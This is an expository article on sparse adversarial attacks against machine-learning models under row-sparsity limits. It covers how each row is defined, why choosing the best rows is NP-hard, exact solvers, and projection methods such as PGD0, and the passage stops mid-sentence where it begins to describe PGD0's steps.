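# Sparse adversarial perturbations under row-sparsity constraints: why the problem is intractable and how attacks get round it

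## Stating the attack: what counts as a row and what the attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Much of the research on adversarial examples lets the attacker change every part of the input, such as every pixel of a photograph, but only by a small amount. In a sparse attack, the attacker may change only a few parts, such as a handful of pixels, sensors or user accounts, but can often change them a great deal. Each part is usually a block of numbers, since a pixel has three colour values and an account has many attributes. If we write the change as a matrix with one block per row, a row-sparsity constraint limits how many rows may differ from zero.

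### Gradients, projection and PGD

The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs.

Knowing the parameters lets a white-box attacker compute a gradient. The model's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss lists, for every number in the input, how fast the loss rises as that number rises. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, uses this list over and over. In the version that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) sets out, each round moves every input number a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss, and then applies a projection, which replaces the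 result by the nearest allowed one. For a change δ to an input x, one round is

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ)) )

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and Π the projection. "Nearest" means at the smallest straight-line distance, and *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) points out that finding that nearest point is an optimisation problem in its own right. With a limit on the size of each number the problem is trivial. If the limit is 0.1, a change of 0.13 becomes 0.10 and a change of 0.04 stays as it is. The changes within such a limit form a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its members. The changes that touch at most a few rows do not: halfway between a change to row 1 and a change to row 2 lies a change to both.

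Ordinary PGD does not limit how many rows it changes. Its sign step changes every entry with a nonzero gradient, so a single iteration usually alters the whole input.

### The perturbation matrix and the two forms of the problem

Write the input as a table of d rows with T numbers in each. The perturbation matrix δ has the same shape, and its row δⁱ holds the change to unit i. The row count s(δ) is the number of rows that are not entirely zero, so a row with one altered number counts as much as a row in which every number is different. The attacker's limits are then

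s(δ) ≤ κ, and |δᵢₜ| ≤ η for every entry,

where κ is the row limit and η the magnitude cap. These symbols come from Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, who attack models that forecast many time series together. (Their optimisation problem has the matrix on its side, T by d, though they too call the series rows.) Papers on images mostly write k for the row limit, and in several of them κ stands for something unrelated.

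A perturbation's support is the set of rows it changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks on image pixels, describes every such attack as a search over both the support and the values to put there. Choosing the support is a discrete problem, and choosing the values is a continuous one.

There are two ways to pose the attacker's problem. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, use the distinction to divide attacks on classifiers into two families, and it carries over directly to row counts:

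- **Fixed budget:** maximise L(x + δ, y), where y is the correct label, subject to s(δ) ≤ κ and the magnitude cap.
- **Minimum count:** minimise s(δ), subject to the magnitude cap and to the model's output on x + δ differing from its output on x.

The fixed-budget form suits an evaluator who already has an attacker in mind. If a fraud ring could plausibly take over twenty accounts, the evaluator sets κ = 20 and measures robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. The minimum-count form suits an evaluator who has no such number and wants to know how many accounts an attacker would need. It gives one row count per input, which researchers usually summarise by the mean or the median. A median of 12 means that the attack needs at most twelve rows for half of the inputs. Forecasts have no label to flip, so Liu and colleagues use a fixed-budget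 form that measures damage by how close the model's forecast comes to a false one chosen by the attacker.

The two forms are closely linked. If seven is the smallest number of rows that an attacker must perturb to change the model's answer on an image, no attack with κ = 6 can succeed on that image, but some attack with κ = 7 does. Solving the minimum-count problem for every test input would therefore give robust accuracy at every κ, and Cinà and colleagues plot this kind of curve. In practice, an attack algorithm returns only the best perturbation it has found, so its row count is an upper bound on the true minimum, and the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Cinà and colleagues also warn that a success rate at one budget cannot be compared directly with a median perturbation size, so if one paper reports the former and another the latter, a reader may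 be unable to tell which attack is stronger.

Some attacks impose no hard limit. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) minimise a weighted sum of three terms: the attack loss, a penalty on the number of groups changed and a penalty on the largest change. The user sets the weights instead of κ, and the optimisation determines how many rows change.

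### Choosing the row

Whoever sets up the evaluation decides what counts as a row, and in doing so makes most of their assumptions about the attacker. A good row is a unit that takes the attacker about the same effort to take over, however much they then alter it.

Sensors in a control system fit this description best. *Convex Optimization Based State Estimation against Sparse Integrity Attacks* (2015) assumes an attacker who can compromise at most p sensors and choose their false readings freely. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) also counts the attacked sensors and assumes no bound on the false values. Someone who has broken into a sensor can send a wild reading as easily as a plausible one, but has no influence on the sensors they haven't broken into. A bound on the total size of the perturbation doesn't fit this attacker, because it forbids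 a large error from one compromised sensor while allowing small errors from all the sensors together.

In forecasting, a row can be one time series among many. The attacker of Liu and colleagues wants a wrong forecast for a particular stock and causes it by investing in a few other stock indices, which shifts their valuations. Such an attacker controls the recent values of each chosen series. Counting series suits this attack because every additional market needs a separate operation and adds to the risk of discovery. The fit is looser than with sensors because a bigger shift takes more money, which the row count doesn't measure.

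For a graph, the natural row is the list of one node's features. Graph neural networks make predictions about each node from its own features and those of its neighbours, so an attacker can change the prediction for one node by editing others. Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, imagine someone who hacks a few social-media accounts and edits the users' demographic details to influence what a recommender system shows everyone else. They limit both the number of nodes the attacker can alter and the size of the change at each one.

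Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, describe a similar attacker, a fraudster who hijacks some accounts, but their budget counts individual edits to features and links within a given set of attacker nodes. Twenty edits to one hijacked account therefore count the same as one edit to each of twenty accounts. The second is far harder for someone who has to steal a password for each account, and a row count reflects this by counting 1 row in the first case and 20 in the second. *GAIM* (2024), another graph attack, limits both the share of nodes attacked and the share of features changed in each. Attacking 5% of the nodes cut accuracy to 24.5% on average across three citation networks, and the node limit affected the damage more than the feature limit did.

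In a colour image, a row is usually one pixel, and its entries are the red, green and blue channels. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count a pixel once if any of its channels changes. A pixel altered in all three channels counts as one changed row but three changed entries. The table, which uses a colour scale from 0 to 1, compares this perturbation with one that spreads the same change over three pixels.

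| Perturbation | Entries changed | Rows (pixels) changed | Largest change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 0.2 in each of three channels | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Three pixels, 0.2 in the red channel only | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.35 |

Only the row count distinguishes these two. Heshmati and colleagues argue that for images we should count altered pixels, because an image is a two-dimensional array of pixels and the channels are parts of a pixel. The choice also means that two published robust accuracies "at ten" may describe quite different attackers. A limit of ten pixels allows up to thirty changed entries, while a limit of ten entries allows changes to at most ten pixels, and to as few as four if the attacker uses all three channels.

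Croce and Hein relate the pixel count to failing pixels and to large local changes, such as a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield. The row limit matches failing pixels well, but it matches a sticker less well, because a sticker covers neighbouring pixels and the limit lets the attacker scatter changes across the whole image. Treating a block of pixels as one row models a sticker better. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, slide a square window over the image and treat each position as a group; in one example, a group is 13 by 13 pixels in three channels, or 507 numbers. If the window moves by less than its own width, the groups overlap, so they are no longer separate rows of a matrix and we have to count groups instead of rows.

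In video, a row can be one frame. Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, attacked a model that recognises actions in clips of 40 frames. Perturbing 8 frames fooled it every time, 4 frames 91.8% of the time and a single frame 59.7% of the time. They fixed the frames in advance instead of searching for the best ones, so the best single frame would fool that model at least 59.7% of the time. *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations* (2021) searched for the most influential frame and, by perturbing only that frame, fooled a model called I3D 99.5% to 100% of the time. The two attacks also differed in target model and type of perturbation, so the choice of frame may explain only part of the gap.

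Treating each frame or time step as a row suits an attacker who can change the whole input, but only at certain moments. In *ARB4WM*, a benchmark for controllers that act on camera images, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) say an attacker might miss most frames because computation, communication bandwidth and sensing opportunities are limited. Their sparse attacker perturbs every n-th frame. An attacker free to choose which frames to perturb could do at least as much damage with the same number of frames.

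In forecasting data, a row can be either a series or a time step, and the choice changes which attacker is being modelled, even though the data are the same. The attacker can alter a few series over the whole period if rows are series, or every series at a few time steps if rows are time steps.

Some papers forbid the attacker from changing certain rows. Liu and colleagues forbid any change to the series whose forecast is under attack, so the attacker must perturb the others. Zügner and colleagues allow the same restriction on graphs, and Ma and colleagues exclude the best-connected nodes, arguing that a realistic attacker could not access them. These rules reduce the number of rows the attacker can choose from but don't change the definition of s(δ).

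### The magnitude cap

A row limit alone does not restrict how far each changed row may move. In the pixel attack studied in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a changed pixel may take any value in the image's range, and the algorithm sets each newly chosen pixel directly to an extreme value in every channel. The changed pixels show up as scattered, glaring dots. Croce and Hein show an image that is misclassified after their attack, with no cap on how far each pixel may move, changes only 0.04% of its pixels, all of them plainly visible.

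Attackers who have to get past a human eye or an automatic filter must also limit the size of their changes. Liu and colleagues add the cap η to their forecasting attack to avoid outlier detection. Xu and colleagues observe that changing all pixels slightly and changing a few pixels a lot can both be conspicuous, and they combine a penalty on the number of groups with a hard cap on each entry.

When a cap limits how much each row can contribute, the attacker generally needs more rows, and the effect can be large. On the image just mentioned, an attack with a single cap for all pixels changed 2.7% of them, nearly seventy times as many as the uncapped one. Wei and colleagues found the same trade-off when they limited the number of frames instead. As they cut it from 40 to 1, the average size of the perturbation, by their measure, rose from 0.07 to 1.93. A row limit is therefore hard to interpret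 without its η.

A single cap for the whole input also does not guarantee that nobody notices the changes. The changes to that 2.7% of pixels were still clearly visible, because the eye picks up almost any variation in a flat region such as sky. Croce and Hein replaced the single cap with a local one that scales with how much the colour varies around each pixel and is zero where the colour does not vary along one of the image's axes. The attack again changed 2.7% of the pixels, this time imperceptibly. It succeeded 50–70% of the time on standard models, a rate they describe as lower than the commonly used attacks achieve.

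Changing fewer rows can make an attack easier to detect. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) tested a detector for tampered energy data that compares forecasts from different subsamples of the same history. An attack on 40% of the time steps, tuned to do nearly the same damage as an attack on all of them, evaded the detector slightly less often. The larger change at each changed step made the forecasts differ more.

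A cap on the size of each change makes no sense for some attackers. A hijacked sensor with no filter behind it can report any value. When features are binary, as in the graphs of Zügner and colleagues, every change has size one, so the only limits are on how many entries or rows the attacker can change.

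## Why the exact problem is intractable, and when it is not

### The shape of the allowed set

The set of perturbations that change at most κ rows is not convex, so an algorithm can't always move in a straight line between two of them without leaving the set. With κ = 1, for example, every point between a change to row 1 and a change to row 2 changes both rows, which exceeds the limit.

The row count s(δ) also has no useful gradient. If a row has one nonzero entry and the attacker shrinks it from 0.2 to 0.000001, the row still counts as 1. It counts as 0 only when the entry is exactly zero. So s(δ) is flat as long as the touched rows stay nonzero, and it jumps when one of them becomes zero. If a perturbation touches twelve rows and the limit is ten, the slope of s(δ) is zero along all twelve, so the attacker cannot use it to choose which two to drop. The gradient of the loss does differ between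 rows, but it describes the effect of very small changes, and dropping a row is often a large change.

Both difficulties disappear once the attacker fixes a support. For example, the perturbations confined to rows 2 and 5 form a subspace, because adding two of them or rescaling one still changes only those rows. The magnitude cap restricts this subspace to a box, which is convex, so ordinary PGD can work inside it. The whole allowed set is a union of such boxes, one for each choice of κ rows out of d.

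There can be very many boxes. If a model forecasts ten series and the attacker must leave the target series alone, there are 126 ways to choose five of the remaining nine rows. With 370 series, there are about 5.5×10¹⁰ ways to choose five of the remaining 369 rows. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, there are about 3.3×10²³ ways to choose ten of the 1,024 pixels.

### Rows that act independently

A problem can be easy even when it has many possible supports. A list of 1,024 numbers has just as many subsets of ten, yet a computer can find the ten largest by sorting the list. Sorting also gives an exact solution to the attacker's problem when the model computes a single linear score.

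Suppose the score is a constant plus Σ wᵢₜxᵢₜ, with one weight for each entry of the input, and the attacker wants to raise it. A perturbation changes the score by Σ wᵢₜδᵢₜ. Under the cap, row i can add at most

gᵢ = η Σₜ |wᵢₜ|,

and it adds exactly this much if the attacker moves each entry by η in the direction of its weight's sign. A perturbation with support S therefore raises the score by no more than the sum of gᵢ over S. Since S has at most κ rows, that sum can't exceed the total of the κ largest gᵢ. The attacker reaches this total by taking those κ rows and moving each as far as the cap allows, so no other perturbation does better.

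If each entry can change by at most η = 0.1, a row with weights 3 and −1 can add 0.4 to the score, and a row with weights 2 and 2.5 can add 0.45. An attacker limited to one row should choose the second, even though the first contains the largest single weight. To find the fewest rows that change the model's answer, the attacker takes rows in descending order of how much they can add until the answer changes. For a linear classifier with several classes, the attacker sorts the rows once for each wrong class, using the difference between that class's score and the correct class's score.

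In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove the matching result for binary inputs. Their linear model is a perceptron, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. For example, with weights (3, −5, −2) and input (1, 0, 1), flipping the second input lowers the sum by 5, flipping the first lowers it by 3 and flipping the third raises it by 2. An attacker who needs a lower sum flips the second input and then, if necessary, the first.

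The proof requires only that each row's contribution to the score be independent of the other rows, so it also works for any nonlinear score that is a sum of separate functions of the rows. An ensemble of decision stumps is one example. Each stump compares one number with a threshold, so an attacker can compute the best possible gain from each row separately and then sort the rows by gain.

### Rows that interact

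Sorting fails as soon as a second row changes what the first is worth. This can happen even in a linear model, if it has several outputs and the attacker wants to bring all of them close to chosen values. Let each row be a single number. The outputs then change by Aδ, where A is a matrix with one column for each attackable input, and the attacker wants them to change by some vector b. With squared loss, the problem is

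minimise ‖Aδ − b‖² subject to s(δ) ≤ κ,

which statisticians know as sparse least squares or subset selection.

Suppose an attacker wants to raise each of four outputs by 1 and may change only two inputs. Increasing an input raises each output it affects by the same amount. Input A affects outputs 1 and 2, input B affects outputs 3 and 4, and input C affects outputs 1, 2 and 3. C is the best single input, leaving a squared error of 1, compared with 2 for A or B. But A and B together hit the target exactly, while the best pair that includes C leaves an error of 0.4. Ranking the inputs by their separate effects therefore picks the wrong pair, and so does a greedy search that takes the best input first and keeps it.

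No known method avoids this kind of trap in general, and there is a formal reason to expect none. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length). An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. That would prove P = NP, which most researchers believe is false.

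Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, proved that the minimum-count form is NP-hard. In this form, the goal is to find a δ with the fewest nonzero entries that brings Aδ within a given distance of b. Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, in *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, credit the proof for the fixed-budget form to Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda (1997). Both proofs start from exact cover by 3-sets, the problem of deciding, given m elements and a list of triplets, whether some selection of the triplets contains every element exactly once.

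The puzzle becomes an attack if each element has an output and each triplet has an input, and raising an input raises the three outputs in its triplet by the same amount. The attacker wants every output to rise by exactly 1 and may change m/3 inputs. If an exact cover exists, raising the inputs for its triplets by 1 gives zero error. Conversely, zero error requires changing all m outputs. Each input affects only three, so m/3 inputs can do this only if their triplets don't overlap and therefore form an exact cover. An algorithm that always found the best m/3 inputs would therefore solve the puzzle.

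Nguyen and colleagues observe that the solution in this argument consists of zeros and ones, so the problem stays NP-hard if every entry must be nonnegative. For the same reason, it stays NP-hard if no entry may exceed 1 in magnitude, and rescaling b extends this result to any other cap. They also prove NP-hardness for penalty weights between 0 and 3 when a penalty on the count replaces the limit, as in the attack of Heshmati and colleagues. They leave larger weights open, but rescaling A and b extends the result to those too. For example, multiplying both by 3 turns a problem with weight 5/9 into an equivalent one with weight 5.

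An attacker might accept a perturbation that uses some extra rows and comes only close to the target. *Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014) shows that the worst case remains hard even with both concessions, and even if the algorithm knows that some set of κ columns fits the target exactly. If P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a close fit with fewer than about κ ln p columns, where p is the number of columns to choose from. Under a stronger assumption about NP, a close fit cannot be guaranteed in polynomial time even if the number of columns used may exceed κ by a factor that grows faster than any power of log p.

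These results concern worst-case matrices. If the columns of A are orthogonal, the squared error splits into one term per input and sorting works again. Foster and colleagues also cite guarantees for simple algorithms on matrices whose columns are far from being combinations of one another. *Subset selection in sparse matrices* (2018) instead exploits zeros in the matrix, giving a polynomial-time algorithm for matrices made of many small blocks plus a few shared columns. A forecaster might have this structure if, apart from one or two market-wide series, each industry's series affected only that industry's forecasts. But even with two columns per block and one shared column, the bound on the number of least-squares problems to solve grows as the 36th power of the number of blocks.

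### Neural networks and the triangle

Barceló and colleagues ask whether flipping at most k of a neural network's binary inputs can change its output. They prove that this problem is NP-complete (NP-hard and in NP) for multilayer perceptrons, which are basic neural networks with one or more hidden layers. Their proof uses vertex covers, which are sets of vertices that include at least one end of every edge in a graph. Finding the smallest vertex cover is a classic NP-hard problem.

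A triangle has vertices 1, 2 and 3 and an edge between each pair. Build a network with one binary input per vertex, all starting at 0, and one hidden unit per edge. The unit for the edge between vertices i and j computes

uᵢⱼ = max(0, 1 − xᵢ − xⱼ),

which is 1 if both inputs are 0 and 0 if either input is 1. The network outputs 1 if ½ − u₁₂ − u₁₃ − u₂₃ is at least zero, and outputs 0 otherwise. (Barceló and colleagues chain several layers of logic gates to build the network for any graph, but one hidden layer is enough.)

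| Inputs flipped to 1 | u₁₂ | u₁₃ | u₂₃ | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

No single flip changes the output, because each vertex leaves the opposite edge uncovered, but any two flips do. The minimum for this network is therefore two, which is the size of the triangle's smallest vertex cover. The construction works for any graph and adds only one unit per edge, so a fast method for finding the fewest flips in every network would find smallest vertex covers just as fast.

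Real-valued inputs don't make the attack easier. If the attacker changes neither input at the ends of an edge, that edge's unit stays at 1 and keeps the score at −0.5 or below, however much the other inputs change. So the support of every successful attack is a vertex cover, and with η = 1 every vertex cover supports a successful attack. The row-limited problem with a magnitude cap is therefore NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer.

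The example also shows that finding the fewest flips is NP-hard for ensembles of depth-two decision trees, although sorting solves the problem for ensembles of stumps. On binary inputs, a depth-two tree can compute the same function as an edge unit by checking one end of the edge and then the other, so adding up one such tree per edge reproduces the network.

### Choosing rows and choosing values

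In the triangle network, the only hard part is choosing the rows. The score is a concave function of the inputs, so once the support is fixed, finding the best values is a convex problem that standard methods solve. The attacker can just raise every chosen input to 1. Choosing the support is also the only hard part of sparse least squares, which becomes an ordinary least-squares problem with bounds once the support is known.

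The problem is harder for most networks. Barceló and colleagues also study a version in which the inputs that may change are chosen in advance. For multilayer perceptrons, deciding whether some change to those inputs alters the output is still NP-complete. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives a short argument for the case where every input may change. For functions that a logic circuit can compute, deciding whether flipping some set of inputs, of any size, changes the output amounts to deciding whether a logical formula is true for every assignment of its variables. That problem is also intractable unless P = NP, even without a row limit.

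| Model and goal | Best values for a given support | Best support |
|---|---|---|
| One linear score | Easy | Easy, by sorting |
| One decision tree | Easy | Easy |
| Linear model, squared loss over several outputs | Easy | NP-hard |
| Vertex-cover networks like the triangle | Easy | NP-hard |
| Multilayer perceptrons in general | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A similar split appears in research on explaining a network's decisions. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, look for a small set of inputs that, if held constant, keeps the output the same with high probability when the other inputs vary at random. Checking one candidate set is hard, and so is searching through all the sets. Ignoring borderline probabilities makes the check easy, because a computer can then do it by sampling, but the search remains hard. Unless P =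 NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest set within any useful factor. This is a different problem from finding attacks, but it suggests that better optimisation of the values would not remove the difficulty of choosing rows.

An attack on a real network can therefore fail for two reasons. The algorithm may have chosen the wrong rows, or it may have chosen the right rows but stopped at poor values for them. Trying every possible set of rows would rule out only the first problem.

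### How the difficulty grows with the row limit

An evaluator who cares only about κ = 5 might reasonably disregard NP-hardness, because trying every set of five rows takes at most a number of steps proportional to d⁵, which is polynomial in d. For small limits, the important question is whether the exponent has to grow with κ.

For vertex-cover networks, a branching search solves the problem exactly. It picks any edge whose unit is still 1. At least one of the edge's two ends must be in the support, so the search tries each in turn and repeats, stopping after κ choices. This takes about 2^κ rounds, each taking time proportional to the size of the graph. With κ = 10, that is about a thousand rounds, whether the input has a hundred rows or a million. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if it has an algorithm whose running time is some function of κ multiplied by a fixed power of the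 input size.

The problem is harder for a network with one hidden unit per vertex instead of one per edge, where each unit computes the larger of 0 and 1 minus the sum of the inputs for its vertex and all that vertex's neighbours. The unit stays at 1 until the attacker touches the vertex or one of its neighbours. An attack on κ rows succeeds exactly when the touched vertices dominate the graph, meaning that every other vertex has a neighbour among them. *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a survey by Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh, lists the search for κ dominating vertices as complete for the class W[2]. W[2] contains the class W[1], and researchers believe that the hardest problems in both are not FPT, much as they believe that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

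Barceló and colleagues reach a related conclusion for deeper networks with weights of limited precision. They show that as the number of layers grows, finding the fewest flips is hard for higher levels of another series of classes, which they call the W(Maj)-hierarchy. If those levels differ, depth makes the attacker's exact problem harder, though it is already NP-hard for shallow networks.

Until October 2026, researchers often used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to make sharper statements about running times. ETH held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time, where 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. OpenAI refuted ETH with a faster algorithm, published with a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*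 (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the algorithm's exponent is roughly n·log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second computer-checked refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found without human input. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler one.

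The refutation removes the support for a family of lower bounds. The best known concerns cliques, which are sets of vertices that are all connected to one another. Under ETH, no algorithm could find a clique of k vertices among n in time n^o(k), where o(k) is an exponent that grows more slowly than k, so trying every set of k vertices was close to the best possible. Any paper that carried this bound over to sparse attacks now lacks a proof for it, but the bound may still be true, and Fortnow warns on the Computational Complexity blog against concluding that it is false.

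If ETH were false, the NP-hardness result would still rule out a polynomial-time algorithm, assuming only that P ≠ NP. W[1]-hardness would still be evidence that a problem is not FPT, because it relies on the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1], which ETH implies but which could hold without it. Lokshtanov and colleagues note that this weaker assumption is enough to rule out n^o(k) algorithms for dominating sets, though not for cliques. The same bound applies to the dominating-set networks, so for these networks the exponent of the running time must still grow in proportion to κ in the worst case.

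For some attack problems, the refutation does imply a faster algorithm in theory. Lokshtanov and colleagues explain that finding a smallest vertex cover reduces to satisfiability efficiently enough for a faster satisfiability algorithm to carry over, so the time for a vertex-cover network with d inputs no longer has to grow like 2^(cd). No evaluation will run faster as a result. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameter choices that the version of its algorithm with the best running time does only exhaustive search until the input reaches 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

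### Trees and compiled circuits

The exact minimum is also quick to compute for some nonlinear models, the simplest being a single decision tree. An input reaches a leaf by meeting a set of conditions, and the attacker needs to reach a leaf with a different answer. For each such leaf, the attacker counts the rows in which the input violates a condition, skipping the leaf if fixing a violation would exceed the cap. The smallest count over the remaining leaves is the exact minimum. This works for real-valued inputs and for rows with several entries.

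Barceló and colleagues prove the binary version for a broader family, free binary decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches may merge. Their algorithm works upwards from the leaves. A leaf with a different answer gets the value 0, and a leaf with the original answer gets infinity. Each higher node gets the smaller of two numbers: the value below the branch that the input follows, and 1 plus the value below the other branch. The value at the top is the minimum number of flips, and the algorithm runs in time proportional to the diagram's size. No path may test the same feature twice, since otherwise the algorithm could count one flip twice or assume two different values for one feature.

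Shi and colleagues use this to get exact answers for small neural networks with binary inputs and on-off units. They translate each unit into a logic circuit, then compile the whole network into a form that allows fast queries. They tested two networks that classify black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels as handwritten ones or twos. The networks had the same architecture but were trained from different random starting points, and their accuracies were 98.18% and 96.93%. The exact minimum number of pixel flips needed to change the network's answer, averaged over the test images, was 4.47 for the first network and 2.61 for the second.

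Compilation moves the hard computation to an earlier stage, which can also fail. Even compiling a single unit is NP-hard in general. When Shi and colleagues tried to compile single units with 256 inputs and weights given to five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory. Rounding the weights helps, and two digits were enough to keep accuracy at 98.6%, but the exact results are then for the rounded model. The networks in the digit-recognition experiment were also tiny, with two small convolutional layers feeding a single output.

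### Exact solvers

Enumeration is the most direct exact method. Foster and colleagues describe it for linear systems, where the solver goes through every set of κ columns and solves the resulting equations. For a general model, the solver optimises the values separately for each support and keeps the best result.

Suppose each optimisation takes a hundredth of a second. Choosing five of nine rows then takes about a second. With 369 rows, choosing two takes 11 minutes, three takes 23 hours and five takes nearly 18 years. Choosing ten pixels out of 1,024 takes around 10¹⁴ years, and a computer a million times faster would still need around 10⁸ years. Enumeration is therefore useful for a handful of rows at any κ, or for a few hundred rows when κ is 2 or 3. For a neural network, enumeration is exact only if each optimisation is exact, which PGD does not guarantee.

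Mixed-integer programming can often avoid looking at most of the supports. It gives each row a switch zᵢ that is either 0 or 1 and replaces the row limit with

|δᵢₜ| ≤ η zᵢ for every entry, and Σ zᵢ ≤ κ.

If a row's switch is 0, the first condition forces the whole row to zero. If it is 1, the row may move up to the cap. The solver first lets the switches take fractional values, which gives an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. It then fixes one switch at 0 and at 1, computes a new bound for each case, and repeats this with the remaining switches. Whenever a bound is no better than the best attack found so far, the solver discards every support consistent with the switches already fixed.

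A linear model needs no other switches. A network of ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an incoming sum a, needs one more for each unit that could be either on or off, so each of the two sources of difficulty has its own kind of switch. Sorting can reduce the number of ReLU switches. The incoming sum of a first-layer unit is a linear score, so sorting the rows gives its exact highest and lowest values under the row limit. If both have the same sign, the unit can't change state and doesn't need a switch.

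These solvers have no fixed size limit, because their running time depends on how quickly the bounds tighten. As a rough guide, they can often handle linear models with a few hundred rows, but they can realistically solve the problem exactly for a neural network only if the network is small or the cap is tight enough to settle most of its units in advance. Jokar and Pfetsch (2007), in *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, used a solver of this general type to find the sparsest solutions of linear systems and proved optimality for small instances.

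Attacks on image classifiers have used this formulation, but without the exact solver. In *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, Fan, Wu and colleagues write each change as a magnitude multiplied by a 0-or-1 switch and fix the number of switches that are on. They use one switch for every colour value, or 3,072 for their smaller images and 268,203 for their larger ones. At that scale, they replace the switches with continuous variables and alternate between updating the magnitudes and the switches by gradient descent. The method always converged in their experiments, but they have no proof that it must, and the result may not be the best attack.

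An exact solver can be worth running even if it won't finish, because when it stops early it still returns the best attack it has found and an upper bound on what any attack within κ rows could achieve. If that bound is less than the change needed to alter the model's answer, the evaluator has a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within κ rows succeeds on that input.

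## Projecting onto the row limit: keep the strongest rows

Most attacks on large networks find a good perturbation rather than the best one. The most direct approach keeps PGD and changes only its projection, so that each gradient step ends at the nearest perturbation that touches at most κ rows. Finding that perturbation takes a single sort, even for models on which finding the most damaging one is NP-hard. The projection is easy because the squared distance between two matrices is a sum with one term per row, so each row contributes independently. The same is true of a linear score, but generally not of a neural network's loss.

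### Finding the nearest allowed perturbation

Suppose a gradient step has produced a matrix y that touches too many rows. If the attack leaves row i alone, that row adds ‖yⁱ‖² to the squared distance. If the attack touches row i, the closest it can get is to clip each entry to its bounds, which gives a row cⁱ and adds only ‖yⁱ − cⁱ‖². Touching the row therefore brings the result closer to y by

φᵢ = ‖yⁱ‖² − ‖yⁱ − cⁱ‖²,

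which Croce and Hein call the gain. The total squared distance is the sum of all the ‖yⁱ‖² minus the gains of the touched rows. To minimise it, the attack keeps the κ rows with the largest gains at their clipped values and sets every other row to zero.

Without a cap, clipping changes nothing and the gain is the row's squared length. With κ = 1 and the rows (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), the sums of absolute values are 3 and 4, but the squared lengths are 9 and 4. Ranking by squared length finds the nearest point by keeping (3, 0, 0, 0), which leaves a squared distance of 4. Ranking by the sum of absolute values would keep (1, 1, 1, 1) and leave a squared distance of 9.

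A cap can reverse the order. With η = 1 and κ = 1:

| Row | Squared length | Clipped row | Squared distance after clipping | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 9 | (1, 0) | 4 | 5 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | (1, 1) | 2 | 6 |

Keeping (2, 2) leaves a total squared distance of 9 + 2 = 11, and keeping (3, 0) leaves 8 + 4 = 12. An attack that picks the longest row and then clips it therefore misses the nearest point. Clipping first and then picking the longest row can also miss it. If the second row were (1, 1), it would be longer than (3, 0) after clipping, but its gain would be only 2, compared with 5 for (3, 0).

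The same procedure handles other limits on single entries. For an image, the bounds also keep each colour value within its range. If the attack may not change a row, such as the series whose forecast it targets, that row's bounds and gain are both zero.

Unlike with a convex set, the nearest point isn't always unique. *Probabilistic Iterative Hard Thresholding for Sparse Learning* (Bergamaschi, Cristofari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of (3, 1, 1) with at most two nonzero entries allowed, where (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) are equally near.

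### PGD₀

Croce and Hein built this projection into an attack on images called PGD₀. It works as follows:

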